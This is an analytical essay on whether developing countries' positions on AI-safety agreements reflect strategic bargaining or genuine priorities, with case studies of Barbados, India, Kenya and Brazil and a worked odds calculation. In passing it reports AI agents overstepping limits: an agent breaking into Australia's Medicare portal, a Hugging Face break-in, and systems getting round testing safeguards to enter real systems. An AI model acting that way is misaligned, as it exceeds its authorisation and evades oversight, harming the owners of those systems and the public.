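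The more the two parties' wishes differ, the less the donor can learn from what the government says. If the government wanted $25 million more than it needed, its statements would tell the donor nothing, and the donor's best choice would be to give $50 million whatever it heard. The same reasoning applies when a government might gain something by saying that AI frightens it, or that it doesn't. Crawford and Sobel's model assumes a single conversation and no way to check what the government says. In practice, ministers meet every year and donors can send auditors, so governments' statements are usually somewhat more informative.

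The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1997 how a state can make others believe its military threats. It can sink costs by spending money it will not get back, as when it mobilises troops. It can also tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer if it later backs down, as when a leader makes a promise to voters who would punish a retreat. Either act is a costly signal because a government that was bluffing would usually be unwilling to accept the loss.

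A government sinks a cost when it pays for an AI testing team before any foreign money arrives, and it ties its hands when it promises voters a law against its own developers. Signing a declaration does very little of either. Even the first two acts show only that a government wants something badly, which may not be safety. Kenya, for example, might pay for a testing team because it fears AI or because it hopes to attract foreign laboratories.

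### The price of a vote

Ten of the UN Security Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately. Their votes therefore gain and lose value on known dates, mostly for reasons unrelated to how much aid the countries need. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker used this timing in 2006 to estimate what a vote is worth.

Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it sat on the UN Security Council, and UN aid by 8 per cent. For a typical developing country, this meant about $16 million a year more from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. In years with a major diplomatic crisis, the extra aid rose to $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN. The increase began around the time a country won its seat and disappeared after it left.

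These averages do not show that any government sold a particular vote, since the aid may have bought goodwill or a hearing. But the United States has sometimes openly tied aid to a vote. When Yemen voted against authorising war with Iraq in November 1990, an American official told its ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote Yemen ever cast, and Washington then cut off about $70 million a year in aid.

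Support for an AI text is probably worth less at present. The Security Council needs nine votes to adopt a resolution, so one vote can matter a great deal. One vote among 193 in the General Assembly, or one more signature on the Call for Control, matters much less. Indonesia had virus samples, and Niger and Libya lay on migration routes, so each had something other governments needed and could not easily get elsewhere. Most developing countries have nothing comparable in AI. A binding treaty would give some of them more to bargain with, because developers could move to any country that stayed outside it and had enough electricity and chips.

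### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Barbados has about 280,000 people and no frontier AI company. The World Bank classifies it as a high-income country, but the UN counts it among the small island developing states.

More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, though the UN had expected about 150, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The organisers planned no negotiated text and left out military AI. Global Issues reported beforehand that the United States was sending a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were expected.

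Some Barbadians had more immediate concerns. In *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), published in Barbados Today, Robert Chase answered the title's question with "Maybe". Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Chase took the developers' warnings seriously but said his thoughts were "closer to home". Earlier that month, according to Joseph's *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (2026), financial regulators had found no measurable evidence that AI currently threatened the country's financial system as a whole, though they wanted closer monitoring.

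In a public conversation with António Guterres, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be "a condition of the sale" (allAfrica, 2026).

A kill switch of this kind would give Barbados some control over AI systems that its banks and ministries had bought. It would do less against AI systems that break in from outside. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was doing research for OpenAI, so Australia had no sale to cancel. Liability would cover both cases if Barbados could make a foreign company pay.

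Barbados would also have trouble getting a developer to accept the condition, because a company could give up such a small market at little cost. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron proposed requiring companies to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. The EU, with about 450 million people, could enforce such a rule much more easily. Caribbean states buying together would have more influence than Barbados alone, though still much less than the EU.

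After the summit, Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, linked the summit to the Call for Control. As host, Barbados associated itself with the principle of human control, a weaker commitment than signing the Call.

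The participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. The summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asked governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

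Some of this computing power would serve safety. Guterres cited a brief, published the day before by the UN's scientific panel, to argue that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A country needs computing power and trained staff to find such failures. But the same chips could run a commercial chatbot, so a donor would have to look at how countries used them.

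At the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things themselves. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said in advance that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation. States could use it to build their own safety institutions.

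In the accounts by Xinhua and the UN, nobody made support for human control conditional on the chips or the money. The participants asked for human control and the resources together, which is milder than what India and China did over the ozone layer. Two months earlier in New York, Sebastian Bastian, a minister from the Bahamas, had asked for much the same resources without tying them to a catastrophe. He wanted money for skills, better hurricane forecasting, shared Caribbean expertise and a part in designing the technology, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Caribbean governments evidently want these things even when the subject isn't safety, though raising safety may still have made donors more willing to listen.

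### A fund without money

The request for money has a longer history at the UN. In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for AI to help countries without the means to develop or use it. Governments did not agree to create the fund, but in the Global Digital Compact, adopted that month, they asked him for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the UN's *Objective 5.9*. His July 2025 report aimed to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", as quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

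At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). Split equally among the G77's members, that would be a little over $20 million each. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, or about $3 billion every four days, according to Stanford University's AI Index (cited in Cai and Guan, 2026, *The Differentiated Global South*).

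In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still a proposal in Bridgetown. The UN had made more progress with a network for sharing expertise, which has 27 centres in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the donors.

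The proposal suits both those who want AI distributed more fairly and those who want it to be safer. A donor worried about catastrophe might reasonably ask how much of the $3 billion would pay for testing models and responding to incidents. A recipient might answer that a country with no AI specialists cannot test models, so general training has to come first. A fund that paid for both would attract more recipients but would be harder to defend to donors who care only about safety.

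### BRICS and China's offers

The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on the global governance of AI at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. They called for the UN to be at the centre and for a "more balanced approach". According to Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, an essay critical of American technology companies, the leaders also defended the right to development and digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over its own data and technology.

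Such a statement shows what the members could agree on, which may be less than any of them believes. Two members, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, still signed the Call for Control the following year.

Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, expect the Global South to cooperate loosely on particular questions, such as affordable computing power, without becoming a third force beside the great powers. They sort its governments by what they can do and what they want:

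- most African Union members put development first;
- the Southeast Asian group ASEAN balances outside rules against its own needs;
- India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia try to shape rules themselves;
- Pacific and Caribbean islands rely on regional and international bodies.

Barbados fits the last group only partly, because it used a UN meeting to press its own demands.

China has made developing countries a series of offers. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. That September China promised these countries ten training programmes by the end of 2025, and in December it started a UN group on capacity-building with Zambia. Chinese companies also release capable models that anyone can download, so a government short of money can use them without an American contract.

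In July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Beijing says the UN should lead on AI, but it would presumably have more influence in the new organisation. That month, Guterres said at China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that a handful of countries could not govern AI (UN News, *Guterres*, 2026).

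China gains customers, goodwill and perhaps votes. Recipients gain training and technology, and can use a Chinese offer to seek a better American one. Washington has been promoting its own AI exports and its "innovation sovereignty" partnerships. A government that praises both plans may be keeping its options open.

Accepting an offer can also limit a country's later choices. If its ministries build their services on one supplier's models and chips, changing supplier becomes expensive, and the supplier's government gains influence over the country. Cai and Guan recommend contract clauses that prevent this lock-in. They do not limit the advice to American suppliers, so it would apply to Chinese ones too.

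### Believing in the danger and charging for help

A government can believe that AI is dangerous and still ask for something in return for helping. India and China did not doubt that the ozone layer was thinning when they held out for a fund. Mottley has asked rich countries and development banks for climate finance for years, most prominently in the Bridgetown Initiative of 2022. Few people would conclude that she doubts climate change, especially since Barbados lies in the path of Atlantic hurricanes.

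A government that believes the warnings may even ask for more help than one that thinks they are fiction. If it expects AI agents to break into its banks, it has a stronger reason to want testers and incident teams, and if it has no money for them, it will ask for money. Its request would then come from its priorities, though a diplomat from another government might see it as the opening of a negotiation.

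A government that sincerely fears a threat may still hold out when bargaining over it, as Indonesia did when it withheld virus samples while Indonesians were dying of bird flu. The best argument against holding out is that delay puts the government's own people at risk, which makes its threat to refuse less credible. For AI that risk is much smaller, since a delayed signature from Barbados does not make an agent more likely to escape from an American laboratory. A small state can therefore demand something in return for its support without adding much to the danger it fears.

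Bargaining does not prove belief either, as Niger's migration deal with Europe showed.

### Who gets called strategic

Critics of this approach can say that calling a government's position "strategic" is itself a bargaining tactic, because it shifts attention from what the government is asking for to why it is asking, and so makes the request easier to refuse. The American health secretary did this when he reduced Indonesia's case over virus samples to a wish to be paid. Officials in rich countries are also more likely to use the word about poor countries than about themselves.

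Rich states bargain over AI at least as hard. Macron's plan to make market access depend on the Paris Call is issue linkage. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South, where his company sells it. According to Bot Populi, the Trump administration began threatening tariffs in February 2025 against countries that regulated American digital companies. India came under pressure to give up digital taxes and rules that keep data inside the country.

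The essay also says it was no coincidence that American tariffs hit Brazil a month after the BRICS statement, but that claim is too strong. Trump objected to Brazil's treatment of American social media companies and to the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and neither complaint depended on what BRICS leaders had said about AI.

The objection is a good reason to apply the word to every government by the same standard, but the word is still useful because donors need to know whether money would change a government's position. A demand can also be fair even if the motive is strategic. Indonesia, for example, used its virus samples to bargain, and WHO's members later accepted much of its argument.

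## How to tell the two apart

Outsiders cannot see whether a government is bargaining or really puts other problems first, but they can look for conduct that is more likely under one motive than the other. A donor can learn little from an empty budget line for AI safety, for example, because a government might have one for either reason.

Six questions about conduct usually tell more:

1. Does the government bear a cost for its position?
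2. Does it say the same in every forum and at home?
3. Do its budget and laws match what it says?
4. Does its objection end when others meet its demand?
5. Does its position move with new evidence?
6. Does its position follow its exposure to the danger or its bargaining power?

The questions apply to supporters as well as objectors, since a government can also sign a text to gain something.

### What a position costs, and where a government repeats it

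A government that keeps its position despite losing something by it probably means what it says. In July 2025 Donald Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, partly over Brazil's treatment of American social media companies. Two months later Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, signed a law that requires online platforms to do more to protect children. If Lula had only wanted a better deal from Washington, he would have had good reason to delay signing it.

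This test can mislead because a party may accept losses as a tactic while holding out for a better deal. A union on strike gives up wages in the hope of winning more, and Indonesia went without proper tracking of its bird flu strain while it bargained with its virus samples. The same loss also hurts Barbados much more than it hurts the United States. Governments have so far given up nothing for most of their positions on AI, so the test often gives no result.

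The second test is whether a government changes its account to suit its listeners. If it tells donors that it is terrified of AI and tells investors that the fears are exaggerated, at least one statement is probably strategic, because a government with a settled view has less reason to vary what it says.

Poor countries can fail this test simply because they are short of staff. Brazys and Panke, in *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, examined 154 resolutions that came back to the Assembly between 1999 and 2010. India and China each changed their vote on about three of these resolutions in a typical yearly session, while Tuvalu and Vanuatu each changed theirs on more than thirty. The poorest countries, with incomes of around $150 a person, had an 18.5 per cent chance of changing any given vote, nearly seven times that of the richest. One diplomat explained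 that in small missions "sometimes delegates here write their own instructions".

Aid also seems to matter. Countries that received aid worth about 30 per cent of their economy were roughly a quarter more likely than countries without aid to change a vote they had already changed. Brazys and Panke think this fits vote-buying but does not prove it. A consistent position may still be insincere, because a large foreign ministry can easily repeat a bargaining position in every capital.

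### When the vote changes because the question changed

Votes are also hard to compare over time because the resolutions change. Suppose a state votes with the United States on five of ten resolutions. The next year the same ten return, along with ten about a new war, and the state opposes the United States on all the new ones. Its agreement falls from 50 to 25 per cent, although its views have not changed.

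Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, separated changes in what states want from changes in what they vote on. They estimated a position for each state in each year from 1946 to 2012, on a single line that runs from opposition to support for the international order led by the United States. The core of the model is short:

Z = β × θ + ε

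Here θ is the state's position that year, and β measures how strongly the resolution divides states along the line. The last term, ε, is random variation with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The state votes yes if Z is above an upper cutpoint, votes no if Z is below a lower one, and abstains in between. For a resolution with a β of 1 and cutpoints at 0 and 1, the chances are:

| State's position (θ) | Yes | Abstain | No |
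|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 24% | 7% |

The Assembly votes on some resolutions almost every year, and these link the estimates from one year to the next. The model keeps β and the cutpoints the same each time such a resolution returns, so if a state starts voting differently on it, that counts as a change in the state's position. A new resolution gets its own β and cutpoints, so a burst of votes about one war distorts the estimates much less. The model also assumes that a state's position usually changes gradually.

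In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked AI models to vote on 5,555 contested resolutions from 1946 to 2025 and compared them with states. The results depended on the measure used. On resolutions since 2001, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed most often with China among the Security Council's permanent members, but its estimated position was closest to Russia's. GPT-5 and China both support most resolutions, which raises their agreement whatever the subject. India supported 83 per cent of these resolutions and Brazil 88 per cent, so counting their yes votes would reveal little about their views.

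Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, object that the method assumes that countries disagree along a single line and that a repeated resolution means the same thing every year. They also calculate that measures based on recorded votes leave out the 50 to 90 per cent of the Assembly's resolutions that it adopts by consensus. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, later added a second line for conflict between rich and poor countries, which is probably the more useful of the two for AI.

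There is little AI voting to analyse so far, because the Assembly adopted its main AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025 without a vote. Autonomous weapons are an exception. In December 2023 India was one of four states to vote against the Assembly's first resolution on them, because it wanted to keep the subject in a Geneva forum that works by consensus. A year later only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed a second resolution. A researcher would need to check whether the two resolutions contained the same requests before concluding that India's view had softened.

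### Budgets, offers, evidence and power

Ministers can call everything a priority in a speech, but they have to choose in a budget. The most useful evidence is a government contradicting its own stated reasons, for example by calling safety tests unaffordable while buying thousands of AI chips. But budgets and laws can come from abroad, as Niger's smuggling law largely did, and spending figures mean little without knowing what a country can do. Cai and Guan warn that without figures on capability, comparing governments' aims becomes a superficial comparison of policy texts.

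The fourth test, whether an objection ends when others meet the demand, is the closest to an experiment, but it is easy to misread. A government that drops its objection after a payment may have been bargaining, or it may have sincerely objected because it couldn't afford to hire AI testers, a problem the payment solved. Comparing the payment with the stated obstacle helps tell these apart. If the complaint was about staff, for example, money for testers' salaries would address it, but a trade concession would not. It also helps to see what happens when donors refuse for good, because a bargaining government then has little reason to go on objecting unless it hopes the donors will change their minds.

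If a government disagrees about priorities, new evidence should affect its position. For example, if an AI agent hacks a neighbouring country's tax office, a finance minister might move AI from twentieth to twelfth on the list of priorities. A government that is bargaining may instead ask for more money, since frightened donors will pay more. Researchers should therefore look at whether a government responds to such an incident by acting on the risk or by raising its price. Governments that accepted the danger years ago would have no reason to revise their views after an incident.

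The last test is whether a government's position changes over time with its exposure to AI or with its bargaining power. Exposure includes how many public services a country runs online and how many of its workers AI could replace. Bargaining power comes from its market, its electricity, its engineers or a seat on the Security Council. If a government's objections harden when it wins a Council seat and fade when it leaves, bargaining is the better explanation. Exposure and bargaining power can rise together, though. Indonesia, for example, had both the most bird flu deaths and the virus samples that other countries wanted.

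### A worked example

The tests rarely all agree, so a researcher has to combine them. Suppose a state opposes a UN treaty on frontier AI. Before looking at its record, the researcher thinks priority disagreement and strategic positioning are equally likely explanations, so the odds are 1 to 1. The researcher then learns three things and estimates how likely each would be under either explanation. All the figures are invented.

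| Observation | If priority disagreement | If strategic positioning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps objecting after other states offer access to AI models and chips | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Its budget ignores the risk | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4/3 |
| It signs a bilateral AI security deal while opposing UN action | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the three ratios:

1 × 3 × 4/3 × 1/3 = 4/3

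Odds of 4 to 3 give a probability of about 57 per cent that the state has a priority disagreement. Its continued objection is strong evidence for this, because a state that only wanted access would usually stop objecting once it had some. The bilateral deal is equally strong evidence against it, because a state that can spare staff to negotiate about AI security has not ranked the subject very low. The budget is much weaker evidence, since an empty budget line is likely under both explanations.

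The answer is fragile, as changing one figure at a time shows:

| Change | Odds | Chance of priority disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| A bargaining state is likelier to keep objecting (0.4, not 0.2) | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| A state with other priorities is likelier to sign a bilateral deal (0.4, not 0.2) | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| A bargaining state is likelier to ignore the risk in its budget (0.8, not 0.6) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
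| The researcher starts at 1 to 3, not 1 to 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, for a given motive, one observation doesn't make another more or less likely. That assumption is unlikely to hold here. If the bilateral deal already supplied the chips, for example, the other states' offer would be worth little even to a bargaining state, which might then go on objecting with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2. The first ratio would fall from 3 to 1.2, and the final answer from 57 to 35 per cent. Similarly, a shortage of specialists could explain both the empty budget and the refusal to negotiate, in which case multiplying their ratios would count the shortage twice.

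This calculation cannot settle an argument about a real government, but it shows people who disagree which figure they disagree about.

### India, Kenya and Brazil

India, Kenya and Brazil all want more access to AI, but only Kenya was among the first to sign the Call for Control. The table compares their records.

| | India | Kenya | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plan | IndiaAI Mission (2024), with computing power as the largest item | Strategy for 2025 to 2030, built on infrastructure, data and research | Plan for 2024 to 2028, mostly for business innovation and infrastructure |
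| Share for safety or governance | About 0.2% of $1.25 billion | Unclear | About 0.4% of $4 billion |
| Rules at home | Existing laws and guidelines | Data protection law of 2019 | AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 |
| Safety institute | Its own since 2025 | In the international network since 2024 | None in the international network |
| Seoul statement on severe AI risks, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

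India's government does not deny the danger. Opening the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi described the "paper clip problem", in which a machine whose only goal is making paper clips uses up the world's resources. He concluded that AI needs clear human values and safety rules that outsiders can verify, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1* (2026).

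India has also said much the same thing in different places. In June, Modi told the G7 summit in France that inclusivity, security and the public good should guide the use of technology (IANS's *G7 Summit*, 2026). In July, a junior foreign minister told the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva that developing countries must first close their "glaring capacity gaps", and that the UN was the right place for the discussion (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026). In September, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, warned that AI must not create new divides (Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*, 2026) and told the General Assembly that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem (IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN*, 2026).

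India's spending supports the claim that it puts development first, but not the claim that it cannot afford safety work. The IndiaAI Mission set aside about $2.5 million of its $1.25 billion for safe and trusted AI. Modi said in February that India had 38,000 graphics processing units and would install 24,000 more within six months. Abhishek Singh, who leads the Mission, argued that identifying the risks of frontier models was not enough without the technical tools to test for them. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that his main example was language, since developers test most models largely in English and India has 22 official languages.

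Losing access to American AI models alarmed India most in the summer of 2026. In early June the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off both worldwide. India raised the matter in Washington at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the top official at India's electronics ministry, said American officials had promised not to cut off access once they had provided it.

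India kept its objection even after Washington promised what India had demanded. This does not show that the objection was sincere, because Washington opposes the Call for Control and its promise gave India no reason to sign. The governments behind the Call do not appear to have offered India anything comparable.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July did not noticeably change India's position. In September Jaishankar said that countries should prepare for AI's consequences (IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026)), and that a technology that had promised hope had become a source of anxiety. But the misuse he described to the General Assembly was bias and a loss of mutual respect. India had already accepted the possibility of severe risks in 2024, so the incident may have added little to what it believed.

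The Goan's *India AI Impact Summit and rise of development-first AI* (2026), an opinion column, argues that large developing economies do not dismiss safety but fear exclusion from AI more than runaway superintelligence. The budget and speeches fit that account better than India's choice of forum does. India defended consensus-based forums, where it can block what it dislikes, on autonomous weapons in 2023 and in the 2021 climate vote. It is therefore probably sincere in ranking AI safety below access to AI, while its resistance to outside rules protects its freedom of action. More money for testing would affect that ranking much more than the resistance.

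A government can also support a text strategically, so the tests apply to Kenya too. Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes as a founding member in November 2024, well before the incidents and the Call. In February 2026 Philip Thigo, its special envoy on technology, said that Kenya was still the network's only member from the Global South. Membership may also bring training and status, but Kenya joined early, and few other developing countries tried to join.

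Kenya has asked for both access and safety. Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026) records that Kenya's information minister, William Kabogo, asked the New Delhi summit for affordable computing power, data, skills and AI that works in Kiswahili. Thigo wanted "safety" to include bias, misinformation and environmental damage. President William Ruto then signed the Call, which includes a promise not to widen the gap in access. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland refers to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission, so Ruto's signature is at least a partial response to the summer's incidents.

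Kenya also has something to lose from cyberattacks. In July 2023 hackers disrupted eCitizen, the portal through which Kenyans use thousands of government services. Signing risked some American goodwill when Kenya was seeking American investment in data centres, but the text was not binding. Kenya's spending on AI safety is hard to establish, and its national AI strategy is mainly about development. The evidence suggests that Kenya believes in the danger and also wants to be included when other countries write the rules. A budget for testing frontier models would be stronger evidence of that belief than another signature.

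Brazil has the most consistent record on technology companies and the thinnest on frontier AI. In New Delhi, Lula compared AI with aviation, atomic energy and genetic engineering, which he said can improve life or "cast shadows on the destiny of humanity". He listed mostly present dangers, such as disinformation, violence against women and insecure work, along with autonomous weapons. He also said that when a few control algorithms and infrastructure, the result is domination, not innovation.

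Brazil has tried to regulate AI at home. The Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, and Lula said in February 2026 that Congress was still discussing it. The national plan gives only about $18 million of its $4 billion to regulation and governance, but that is about seven times what India set aside for safe and trusted AI. The child protection law, which Lula signed despite the tariffs, is the strongest costly signal in any of the three records, although it concerns social media harm, not catastrophic AI risk.

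Brazil's stated preference for the UN does not explain its absence from the first signatories of the Call. Lula told the summit that Brazil was taking part in China's plan for an AI cooperation organisation and talking to a partnership that began in the G7, but that neither could replace the UN. The Call's signatories want an institution built on existing international mechanisms, which is close to what Lula wanted. Perhaps Brazil disliked the emphasis on frontier models, or perhaps the organisers never asked it to sign. Lula spoke five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so his speech is not evidence of how Brazil reacted to it. A real difference in priorities is the likelier explanation for Brazil, though this is less certain than for India.

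### Two past disputes

Two older disputes are easier to judge because more of the record is public:

- Indonesia bore a heavy cost, refused a vaccine offer for itself alone and used its samples when they were most valuable, so it was bargaining for a principle it probably believed in.
- India in 2021 risked little by its vote, had given the same reasons for years and later met its target for clean power early, so it was disputing the forum and the money but not the danger.

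### Where the tests fail

Mixed motives are the hardest problem. The worked example treats the two explanations as alternatives, but Indonesia and India each had both motives to some degree. A result of 57 per cent means that priorities are slightly more likely to be the right explanation, not that they make up 57 per cent of the state's motive. When both motives are present, it is more useful to ask which parts of its position a government would change if it received money, since it might accept paid testers and still refuse foreign inspectors.

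Ministries within a government also disagree. India's electronics ministry negotiated over access in Washington, while its foreign ministry spoke for the Global South in New York. In other countries, a health minister might want strict rules on AI and biology while a trade minister tries to attract the companies that would have to obey them. An outsider who assumes each minister speaks for the whole government may mistake an internal disagreement for a bargaining tactic. The actions of whoever can commit the government, usually the head of government or the finance ministry, deserve the most weight.

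Missing data affects poor countries most, because they publish less and send fewer people to meetings. Outsiders may fill the gaps with their existing suspicions. Rich countries have gaps too, because they keep some information secret. Intelligence agencies rarely publish their budgets, so an AI security programme could exist without appearing in any public account.

Finally, testing whether a government drops its objection once its demand is met requires somebody to meet the demand, and for AI hardly anybody has. Donors could run that test by funding exactly what a government says it lacks, without asking it to sign anything. If a government that complained of having no AI testers leaves the donor-funded posts empty for two years, a shortage of money was probably not its main reason for objecting.
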